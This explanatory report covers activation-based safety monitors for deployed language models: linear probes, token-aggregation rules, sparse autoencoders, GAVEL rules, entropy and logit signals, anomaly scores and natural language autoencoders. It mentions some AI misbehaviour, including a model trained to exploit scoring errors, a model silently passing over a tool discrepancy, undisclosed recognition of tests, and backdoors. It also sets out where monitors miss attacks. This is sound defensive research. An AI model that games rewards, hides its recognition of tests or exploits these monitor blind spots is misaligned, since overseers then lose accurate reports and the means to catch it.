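# Continuous runtime telemetry of model internals as a deployment-time safety monitor

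## What it means to record a model's internal state while it runs

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For every token it reads or writes, it computes large arrays of numbers that users never see. An *activation* is the vector of numbers at a given layer for a given token. *Internal telemetry* is the continuous reading or logging of activations, or of values computed from them, while a model serves real users. An alternative safety measure is the *transcript monitor*, usually a second language model that reads only the text and the actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of the service. One reason to read activations instead is cost, since the model has already computed them.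 The other is the hope that they contain something the text leaves out, such as an intention to deceive.

### From a token to an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Transformers for software engineers*, a Made of Bugs walk-through whose author worked on interpretability at Anthropic, explains the design using the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers and represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers. When a model of this size receives the request "How do I kill a Python process?", it first looks up the token "kill" in a table with one row for each of about 50,000 tokens. The vector in that row is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

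Each layer then adds to the vector twice. First, its attention part compares the current position with earlier ones and adds a weighted mix of information from them. Only attention moves information between tokens. Then its MLP part, which is made of simple units called neurons, processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the vector with its own weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model takes a dot product for each entry in its vocabulary, turns the results into probabilities, and samples the next token.

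Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the request "How do I kill a Python process?", the activations at "kill" can reflect only "How do I kill". The words that make the request innocent come later, so only the activations at "Python", "process" and later tokens can reflect them. A monitor's designers therefore have to choose which tokens to read as well as which layers.

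By the end, the model has computed 96 versions of the residual stream for the single token, about 1.2 million numbers, not counting the values inside the layers. Almost none of these numbers are kept after the computation. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) break down the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor serving a 13-billion-parameter model. The weights take about 65% and stay in memory throughout. Close to 30% goes to the key-value cache, which holds the vectors that attention needs when later tokens refer back, and the software assigns and frees that space request by request. Activations share the small remainder. Kwon and colleagues call them "ephemeral tensors", and the software can overwrite them once the next step has used them.

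An activation has to be copied out in time to be kept. This is usually done with a hook, which is code that runs when the computation reaches a chosen point. Hooks in PyTorch, the standard framework for building such models, run only at the boundaries between components. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, DMI-Lib, that can also copy from inside a component. Copying can change the computation it records. On a small Qwen3 model, most hook positions left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on two of attention's intermediate vectors changed it slightly in 16-bit arithmetic because they stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring steps.

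Serving software has been slow to support recording a model's internal state. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms explains the reason for vLLM, the open-source serving program built by Kwon and colleagues. Most deployments don't need hidden states (the layers' activations), so a feature that extracts them must not slow down deployments that don't use it. Since version 0.18, vLLM can save hidden states from chosen layers to disk, but the first version of this feature saved them only for tokens in the prompt, not in the answer.

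### A linear probe and its errors

An activation on its own is a long list of unlabelled numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to give a score for one property, such as harmful intent. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind as an instrument for studying networks, and found that classes became easier to separate with a linear rule the deeper the layer. The formula is

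score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

Suppose an activation x has three dimensions instead of 12,288, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score w·x + b exceeds 0, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. An activation of (1.2, 0.3, 0.8) scores 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5 and raises the alarm. An activation of (0.4, 0.9, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.8 and passes. Many probes then convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns 1.5 into 0.82 and −0.8 into 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 on this scale is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on the raw score. Training adjusts w and b until the converted scores are near 1 for examples labelled harmful and near 0 for those labelled harmless.

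A prompt has many tokens, so the monitor's designer must also decide how to combine their scores. The basic probe that Kramár and colleagues describe reads one layer near the middle of the model and averages over tokens. If one token scores 1.5 and nine others score −0.8, the average is −0.57 and the prompt passes, but a monitor that used the maximum would raise an alarm. An *activation monitor* therefore includes both the probe, or a similar reader, and the rule that turns its scores into alarms, so two monitors built on the same w can behave quite differently.

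Measures of a monitor's performance include the *detection rate*, which is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless cases that do. The example below uses nine invented requests and scores.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Alarm above 0 | Alarm above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for a hospital network | yes | 2.1 | yes | yes |
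| Stealing a colleague's passwords | yes | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| An e-mail posing as a bank | yes | 0.4 | yes | no |
| Working malware, framed as fiction | yes | −0.6 | no | no |
| Killing a stuck Python process | no | 0.7 | yes | no |
| How a firewall works | no | −0.2 | no | no |
| The plot of a heist novel | no | −0.6 | no | no |
| A bread recipe | no | −0.8 | no | no |
| Translating a letter | no | −1.3 | no | no |

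With the threshold at 0, the monitor catches three of the four harmful requests (75%) and flags one of the five harmless ones (20%). Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%. The third measure, *AUROC*, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Four harmful and five harmless requests make 20 pairs. The harmful request scores higher in 16 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 16.5/20, or 0.825. Random scoring would average 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how a monitor performs at the threshold its operator chooses. It is also unaffected by how rare harmful requests are, which largely determines what fraction of alarms are correct in live traffic.

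### What system profilers suggest

Engineers already record what ordinary programs do while they run. A profiler measures where a running program spends its time, and it can stay on permanently. *Google-Wide Profiling* (Rus, Ren and Shi, 2010) reported continuous profiling across data centres with "negligible overhead". The profiling tool that uses the fewest resources is a counter. In an example from *perf Counting* (2014), a short guide to the Linux tool perf, the operating system adds up events as they happen and outputs only totals, such as 20 process creations in five seconds. This takes less processor time and storage than writing the events to a file. A sampling profiler records what the program is doing at regular intervals, by default about a thousand times a second in perf. A full trace records every event with its time.

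Sampling works poorly for rare problems because it averages exceptional events with ordinary ones. *Sampling v. tracing* describes a case at Google in which a quarter of the disk servers had long stalls for an average of half an hour a day, and had done so for three years. A trace of a whole machine showed all its disks pausing together in steps of a quarter of a second, which led engineers to the cause, a quota on processor use. Google's tracing was limited to about 1% of processor time, so engineers could leave it running and go back to a particular bad case afterwards. Misuse of a language model may likewise be confined to a single conversation, which an average over the day's traffic would hide.

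The same comparison gives three designs for monitoring activations. The first, *score and discard*, works like a counter. The serving machine computes the probe's score while the activation is still in memory, raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, and discards the activation. The second, *log scores*, keeps each score with a time and a request identifier. Investigators can then try a different threshold on last month's traffic, but only for properties that a probe was already scoring. The third, *store raw activations*, keeps the vectors themselves, as a full trace keeps events, so a probe first conceived in June can run on activations from March. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens at GPT-3's dimensions, logging one probe's scores produces 1,000 numbers, while storing one layer's activations produces 12.3 million. Overhead measurements and privacy assurances for scoring therefore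 can't be assumed to hold for storage.

Sampling and score logs are the loosest of these pairings, because a sampling profiler skips most moments, whereas a score log can cover every token but records very little about each. Operators can also sample by storing raw activations for one request in a thousand, which would serve research well but would miss any particular dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. Heavy load can also leave gaps in the record. When activations accumulate faster than the hardware can move them, DMI-Lib either delays the model until the recording catches up or skips some requests, depending on the user's preference. Skipped requests matter more in safety monitoring than in performance analysis, because those conversations go unmonitored.

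Instead of storing activations, an operator can recompute them later with a *replay*, which runs a stored transcript through the same model again. Profilers of ordinary programs mostly lack this option. It works for a model because the text and the weights determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences. Replay requires keeping the transcript and the exact version of the model that produced it.

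### Where the comparison fails

When perf reports 20 process creations, the operating system's source code defines what a process creation is, but no specification defines what a model's activations mean, because training produced them. Made of Bugs warns against expecting any single dimension of the residual stream to have a meaning. Information lies along directions, which is why a dot product with a well-chosen w can detect it. But w is derived from examples, so a probe labeled "harmful intent" measures whatever separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training set, and the label is its developer's guess at what that was.

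The guess can be badly wrong. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, which included the Python question. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data but far worse on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to the probes detecting trigger words and the phrasing of instructions rather than harmfulness. These results are strong evidence about the probes tested but weaker evidence about activations in general, because a different training set gives a different w. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, train on "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks.

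Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that an accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from an activation, but does not establish that the model uses it. A monitor can tolerate this up to a point, because an alarm needs only a signal that correlates with harm. But a signal that is only correlated with harm can stop tracking it when the prompts change, when an attacker works to separate the two, or when the developer retrains the model and keeps the old probe.

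### The 2018 neuron-pattern monitor

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed an early method for monitoring activations at run time without interpreting what they mean. They wanted a warning whenever an image classifier in a self-driving car made a decision with no precedent in its training. Their monitor uses a layer close to the output and records whether each neuron is on (a positive value) or off (zero). After training, they run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, every on/off pattern that a correctly classified image produces. In operation, the monitor compares each new pattern with the stored ones for the class the network has chosen. It issues a warning if no stored pattern is within a Hamming distance γ of the new one, where Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns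 differ. For example, if 001 is stored and γ = 1, the patterns 101, 011 and 000 do not trigger a warning either.

On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With the stricter setting, γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and 10.7% of those were errors, so it caught about 69% of the mistakes with a false positive rate near 7%. With γ = 2, it flagged 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of those were errors, so it caught about 16% of the mistakes with a false positive rate of 0.4%. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) compares this scheme with a variant that stores the smallest and largest value each neuron takes in training.

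A warning from this monitor has a definite meaning, which is that the pattern is not in the store. Cheng and colleagues considered this an advantage for safety certification. The advantage does not carry over easily to language models, because they routinely answer prompts that nobody has written before, so a new pattern would be weak evidence of danger. In most later work, researchers train probes to detect a named kind of harm and accept the uncertainty about what the probes measure. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison of such probes with text classifiers for deployed language models, found that the two were competitive in accuracy and made uncorrelated mistakes, which is a reason to run both.

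### Intervening now and investigating later

Telemetry can support live intervention and later investigation, which have different requirements. Live intervention requires a score before the answer reaches the user or the agent acts. A probe can produce that score in time because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. The operator can then refuse the request, stop the output or run a monitor that uses more compute. For this purpose, the system can discard the activations after scoring them. Later investigation starts with an incident, often with a question nobody anticipated when the model handled the traffic, and it requires logged scores, stored activations or a replay.

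Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, make a related distinction between "passive" use of a model's internals, which captures them without changing the generation, and "active" use, which alters them as the model writes. Passive capture can still lead to an intervention. One of their demonstrations estimates, at the last token of the prompt, the probability that an agent's next action will follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output, and flags the step before the model acts.

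Some kinds of evidence for either purpose are stronger than others. Researchers can calculate how much data a design produces, and they can use theory to establish what activations might reveal in principle that a transcript could not. Controlled experiments provide detection rates and false positive rates, but only for cases that researchers selected or wrote, and the harmless prompts with alarming words show how much the results depend on that selection. Deployed systems, such as the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini, face real users and real attackers, but nobody can count the misuse that every monitor missed.

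## Which internal signals can be recorded

The signals an operator can record from a running model differ in what they measure, what labelled examples they need, and whether a person can read them. The usual starting point is probe scores, which a person can read only as numbers. Probes can be trained on a modest number of labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 prompts to train their Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

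### Combining token scores over a conversation

The choice between an average and a maximum matters more as texts get longer, and a Gemini prompt can run to about a million tokens. Write s(j) for a linear probe's score on token j of a text with n tokens, leaving out the constant b. The *mean* is

mean score = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n

The *exponential moving average* (EMA) is a running score that starts at 0 and gives recent tokens more weight. The monitor uses the highest value it reaches:

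EMA(j) = α·s(j) + (1 − α)·EMA(j − 1)

EMA score = maximum of EMA(j) over all j

With α = 0.5, the value in the Gemini tests, each token counts half as much as the one after it.

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector y(j). An *attention probe* then learns two vectors, v to score each token and q to set how much the token counts:

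attention score = Σ exp(q·y(j)) · (v·y(j)) / Σ exp(q·y(j))

Both sums run over all tokens. A probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and it adds up their scores. *MultiMax* drops the weighting and takes the single highest-scoring token for each head:

MultiMax score = sum over heads of [maximum over j of v·y(j)]

The *maximum of rolling means* takes an attention-weighted mean within every run of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest:

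rolling score = maximum over t of [Σ a(j)·(v·y(j)) / Σ a(j)], with j from t − 9 to t

Here a(j) is the attention weight, exp(q·y(j)).

Suppose a request for ransomware takes up ten consecutive tokens in a long text. Those tokens score 3 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (10 × 3 − 990)/1,000 = −0.96, so a monitor that uses the mean misses the request, while one that uses the maximum gets a score of 3 and raises an alarm. For the attention probe, suppose q gives each ransomware token e³ (about 20) times the weight of an ordinary token. The last column of the table replaces the ransomware request with a single harmless token that scores 2 and gets the same extra weight.

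| Combining rule (one head) | 10 harmful tokens among 200 | 10 harmful tokens among 1,000 | 1 stray token among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.80 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 1.06 | −0.33 | −0.94 |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Rolling means of 10, equal weights | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.70 |

The attention probe detects the request in the short text but misses it in the long one, because 990 lightly weighted tokens together outweigh ten heavy ones. Taking a maximum solves this problem, but every extra token can then cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would set off an alarm 63% of the time. Both failures occurred in the Gemini tests on very long prompts, where the mean probe missed 99% of attacks and one MultiMax probe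 with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

Rolling means are a compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose an attention-weighted version for their further experiments. The weighting brings back some of the risk that a stray token will raise an alarm. If the one in the example kept its 20-fold weight inside its window, the window would score 1.07, which is enough for an alarm. The team also gave the design problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the team kept both took maxima in a way similar to MultiMax. However, ordinary attention probes did as well as any other design on public datasets where the test examples resembled the training examples. The advantage of maxima seems specific to long texts that the training data did not cover.

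The choice of aggregation method also affects what an investigator can learn later. MultiMax picks one token per head, so logging that token's position along with the score shows where in the conversation to look, whereas a mean has no single position to log.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels for training. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of many directions, few of them active at once. Barez and colleagues describe its two parts. An encoder E turns an activation h of length d into a longer list z = E(h), usually a whole-number multiple of d, and a decoder D turns the list back into an approximation of h. A common training objective is to minimise

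‖h − D(z)‖² + λ·(|z(1)| + |z(2)| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active entries, and λ sets the balance. With a multiple of 16, an activation at GPT-3's width of 12,288 would become a list of 196,608 entries, nearly all zero. Each entry is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. Researchers label features after training instead of before it, by reading the texts on which each feature is most active.

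A person can read a short list of named features more easily than a probe score, but the list may not include the concept an operator cares about. Barez and colleagues warn that features can also collapse, duplicate one another, or absorb one another, so that a general feature fails to activate in some cases where a more specific one activates instead.

Features can also be the input to a probe. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, selects the 1, 20 or 100 features most informative about a label and fits a linear classifier to those alone. An investigator could then see which of 20 named features had caused an alarm. The evidence that such probes are more accurate than plain ones is weak. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, examines a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on Google's open model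 Gemma-2-9B. Features pooled over several tokens appeared to have an advantage, but it shrank when the plain probes could also combine tokens with attention. The survey cautions that pooling does not explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

Features have also been less useful than hoped in open-ended investigations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents various tools for investigating a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Access to sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. The agents found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. Features are therefore worth recording more for their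 readability than for their accuracy.

### GAVEL's rules over named elements

GAVEL is an attempt to get readable alarms from ordinary labelled training. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, replace one broad label such as "cybercrime" with 23 narrow "cognitive elements". Some describe the topic, such as Taxation. Others describe what the model is doing, such as Threaten, or what it is telling someone to do, such as Click/Enter. The team generated about 300 short texts for each element and had the target model revise each text while thinking about the element. They recorded the activations during the revision and trained one small network to give every element a probability at each token. A logical rule then combines the elements. The rule for phishing, the writing of messages that trick people into giving away information, is

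Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Suppose a user asks for a text message in which a bank asks customers to confirm their accounts. The probability of Create Content crosses its threshold at the fourth token of the answer, and the probability of Click/Enter crosses its threshold at token 31, as the model writes "tap the link below". In GAVEL's experiments, an element typically counts for the rest of the conversation once it has appeared, so the rule now becomes true and triggers the operator's chosen response, such as stopping the output. The log shows which elements caused the alarm and at which tokens.

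Written rules also make mistakes easier to find. The paper's plain-language version of the phishing rule uses "grant" where the formula has Provide/Give. Any reader can spot this mismatch, which would be invisible in a probe's weights. The formula is also broad enough that a birthday invitation with a home address might well satisfy both Create Content and Personal Information.

The reported rates imply high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) on the team's own test set. For phishing, GAVEL on the open model Mistral-7B caught 95% of 100 harmful conversations, and its false positive rate on 500 related but harmless ones rounded to zero, so precision was at least 98%. A classifier trained directly on the misuse categories had a false positive rate of 35% on the same harmless set, which supports using narrower elements. But GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test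 conversations, so the two may share a style. On two outside collections of harmless dialogue, GAVEL flagged 8.8% and 0.8%. If one conversation in a thousand were phishing, precision would be about 1% at the 8.8% rate and 11% at the 0.8% rate.

With training texts only in English, GAVEL detected 86 to 98% of harmful conversations in Mandarin and 95 to 97% in Spanish, across four categories. When harmful content was hidden in harmless chatter, it still detected more than 85% in every category, whereas GPT-4 as a transcript monitor fell to 12% on one category and 15% on another. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on the undisguised conversations, and it is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current transcript monitor would perform. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported in July that the team was presenting GAVEL, still a research project,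 at the Black Hat security conference and aimed to create an open library of rules like those that security teams share for detecting malware.

### Output probabilities

Monitors can also use a model's *logits*, the scores for each vocabulary entry that it converts to probabilities, without copying anything from inside the network. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p·log p

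The sum runs over the vocabulary. A model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.06.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The average entropy of refusals was 0.37 to 0.68 lower than that of harmful answers. Part of that gap may be unrelated to harm, since refusals use stock phrases, which are easy to predict, and a harmless poem would probably have high entropy too.

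Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, computed entropy over the prompt at eight depths in three open models. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final activation-to-logit conversion to an earlier layer. Average entropy barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the trend in entropy across the prompt distinguished them better. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is the share of position pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. For entropies of 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.0, five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ = −0.67.

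The method doesn't require training a classifier, but it does need some labelled examples, because the trend on harmful prompts went down in Llama and Qwen and up in Gemma. It was also worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones written in the same style, which suggests that the trend partly reflects phrasing. *TERM* (2026) tracks a related quantity, the entropy of the model's attention, while the model writes its answer. Harmless inputs also change this entropy, and the paper treats it as a way to adjust the model's behaviour gradually rather than to decide whether a request is harmful.

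A *logit margin* asks a narrower question, which is whether the model is about to comply or refuse. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compare the logits of words typical of compliance with those of words typical of refusal:

margin = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit

Across four open models and three kinds of jailbreak, the average margin over the first five tokens of the answer predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.77. A rule that stopped some answers early, based on when the margin first turned negative, reduced successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no answers to plain harmless requests. All of the reduction came from two kinds of attack, and the rule made no difference in any of the four models against the third, which builds up a misleading context over several turns.

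A person can read the margin directly, and computing it requires word lists rather than labelled conversations. It also requires the logits of specific words, which an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens does not provide. The margin measures compliance, so it can't show on its own whether what the model is complying with is harmful.

### Distance from normal behaviour

Anomaly scores need no examples of harm. The developer collects activations from trusted traffic and measures how unusual each new activation is by comparison, much as the 2018 neuron-pattern monitor did with on/off patterns. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares several such scores. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an activation x lies from the trusted average μ, after allowing for how much trusted activations normally vary in each direction:

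distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes that variation. Suppose trusted activations have two independent dimensions centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The point (3, 0) has a distance of 3, but the point (0, 10) has a distance of only 1, because a value of 10 is ordinary in the second dimension.

The *local outlier factor* compares how crowded the area around a new activation is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. It works better when the trusted data form several clusters, but the monitor has to store the whole trusted set. Another score counts the active sparse autoencoder features that were never active in the trusted data, which at least gives an investigator a list of features to read. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) instead trains a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around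 normal examples and treats everything outside it as unusual.

All of these scores measure novelty, so they have the same weakness as the 2018 monitor when applied to language models, because harmless prompts are often new too. They might also miss an attack that resembles ordinary traffic, and they depend on the trusted set being clean. Their best use in live monitoring is probably to choose conversations for a closer look, since a false alarm then takes up only some of a reviewer's time.

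The same idea works better for checking a model than for checking a single request. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference model trained to match its activations on ordinary text. Large remaining differences indicate behaviour that ordinary text does not bring out. Models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger, stood out by wide margins. Political censorship in released Chinese models produced a detectable but modest difference. A developer could run this check before deployment and use the results to decide which probes to train.

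### Translating activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method, which uses two language models. The *verbaliser* starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and writes a few short passages describing the activation. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target's lower layers, predicts the original activation from that description alone.

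The two parts train together to minimise the average of

‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

At each training step, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations in words, and the reconstructor turns each description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to recover the activations from those descriptions. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

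This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without prior training, the text was garbled even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this also discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor can use. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

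Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLAs' descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

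In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The team took this as a sign that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which features influenced an output supported the finding that the model had calculated the answer early.

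The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each answer and flagged the transcript if any token's description referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned a test. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate also moved in the expected direction when the team rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about recognising tests, but the percentages have no absolute meaning because they depend heavily on how many tokens are sampled.

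Descriptions also contain false statements. When the verbaliser describes text about a Korean dynasty, for example, it may name a source that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because there is no known correct answer against which to check claims about what the model is thinking.

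A deeper objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A verbaliser might also be guessing the nearby text and paraphrasing it, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence against this. It applied one verbaliser to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The descriptions differed even though the input text was identical, so they must have drawn on the activations.

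That experiment also used the verbaliser on models it had not been trained for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that accuracy dropped little on lightly fine-tuned copies, a result that matters to operators who update their models often.

NLAs suit selected cases because each description takes about 500 tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe that takes little compute can screen all traffic and choose a few tokens for an NLA to describe. NLAs are most useful when investigators don't yet know what to look for, because they can't train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says NLA descriptions are easier to read than the outputs of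 earlier tools, which trained researchers still have to interpret. Because the descriptions are open-ended, they can also reduce users' privacy by including traits such as gender or occupation.

### Which layer and which token

Most of these signals are strongest in the middle of the network. The earliest layers mostly reflect individual words, and the last ones mostly help choose the next token. Nikolenko and colleagues focused on a layer about 69% of the way through, somewhat deeper than the one used by the Gemini probes, and found that the entropy trend weakened at the final layer. GAVEL worked best with layers 13 to 26 of Mistral-7B's 32.

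Where in a layer the signal is recorded also matters. GAVEL compared attention outputs with values from inside the MLP. Using attention outputs instead of MLP values raised the average detection rate from 82% to 96% and cut false alarms on general harmless data from 20% to 1%. That result comes from one model and one set of elements, but it is a reason not to assume that the residual stream is always the best source.

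Recording the wrong layer can miss what an investigator wants to find. In the experiment with the model trained to exploit scoring errors, descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned the errors as a known phenomenon. Descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but never that underlying idea. An operator who stores only one layer to save space must therefore guess which questions will come up later, and needs a replay to examine a different layer.

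Choosing which token to read raises a similar problem. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice because attention lets it draw on everything before it, but information also collects at tokens with little meaning of their own. For example, descriptions of the exploited scoring errors appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme was visible at the line break before the second line.

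A reading at the end of the prompt can't capture a decision made halfway through a long task, and random sampling can miss a short passage. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, readings at 50 random tokens revealed the model's recognition that it was being tested less often than its own text did, because the relevant sentences were a small part of an answer of several thousand tokens. A reasonable design would score every token with a probe and reserve fuller readings for turn markers and high-scoring tokens.

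| Signal | What it measures | Labels needed | Readable by a person? | Screening all traffic | Investigating a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | One chosen property | Harmful and harmless examples | Only as a score | Well suited | Shows where to look |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Many directions learned from data | None for training; names added later | Yes, if the names are sound | Possible, with no clear gain in accuracy | Useful, with gaps in coverage |
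| GAVEL elements and rules | Combinations of named activities and topics | Short texts for each element | Yes | Promising; false alarms vary widely by type of traffic | Shows which elements caused the alarm |
| Entropy | How uncertain the next token is | A few, to set the direction | Partly | Weak alone | Limited |
| Logit margin | Whether the model is complying or refusing | Word lists | Yes | Useful early in an answer; misses some attacks | Shows when a refusal failed |
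| Distance from normal | How unusual an activation is | Trusted examples only | Rarely | Suited to choosing cases for review | Finds cases, but doesn't explain them |
| NLA description | Whatever helps to reconstruct the activation | None for the joint training; written summaries to start | Yes, but details may be false | Too slow for every token | Well suited to selected tokens |

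## What recording costs in time, computing and storage

A service might process a billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model that has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so one token's activations take about 16 KB per layer, or about 1.3 MB across all 80 layers. Storing one layer for every token would take about 16 TB a day, and storing all 80 would take about 1,300 TB. Storing only a four-byte score per token would take 4 GB a day.

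Research projects rarely reach this scale. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) took several weeks to months of computing and left about 3 TB of data, most of it hidden states. The service above would produce that much from one layer in about four and a half hours, and from all 80 layers in a little over three minutes.

### The arithmetic of a score

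A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so this model needs about 140 billion operations per token. A linear probe takes two operations per dimension of the activation, or 16,384 in total. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features multiplies the activation by a separate weight vector for each feature, which takes 2 × 8,192 × 65,536, or about 1.07 billion, operations.

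| Reading | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 16 thousand | 0.00001% |
| Linear probes, all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Sparse autoencoders, all 80 layers | 86 billion | 61% |
| Transcript monitor of the same size, reading the text once | 140 billion | 100% |
| A 500-token NLA description of every token | 70 trillion | 50,000% |

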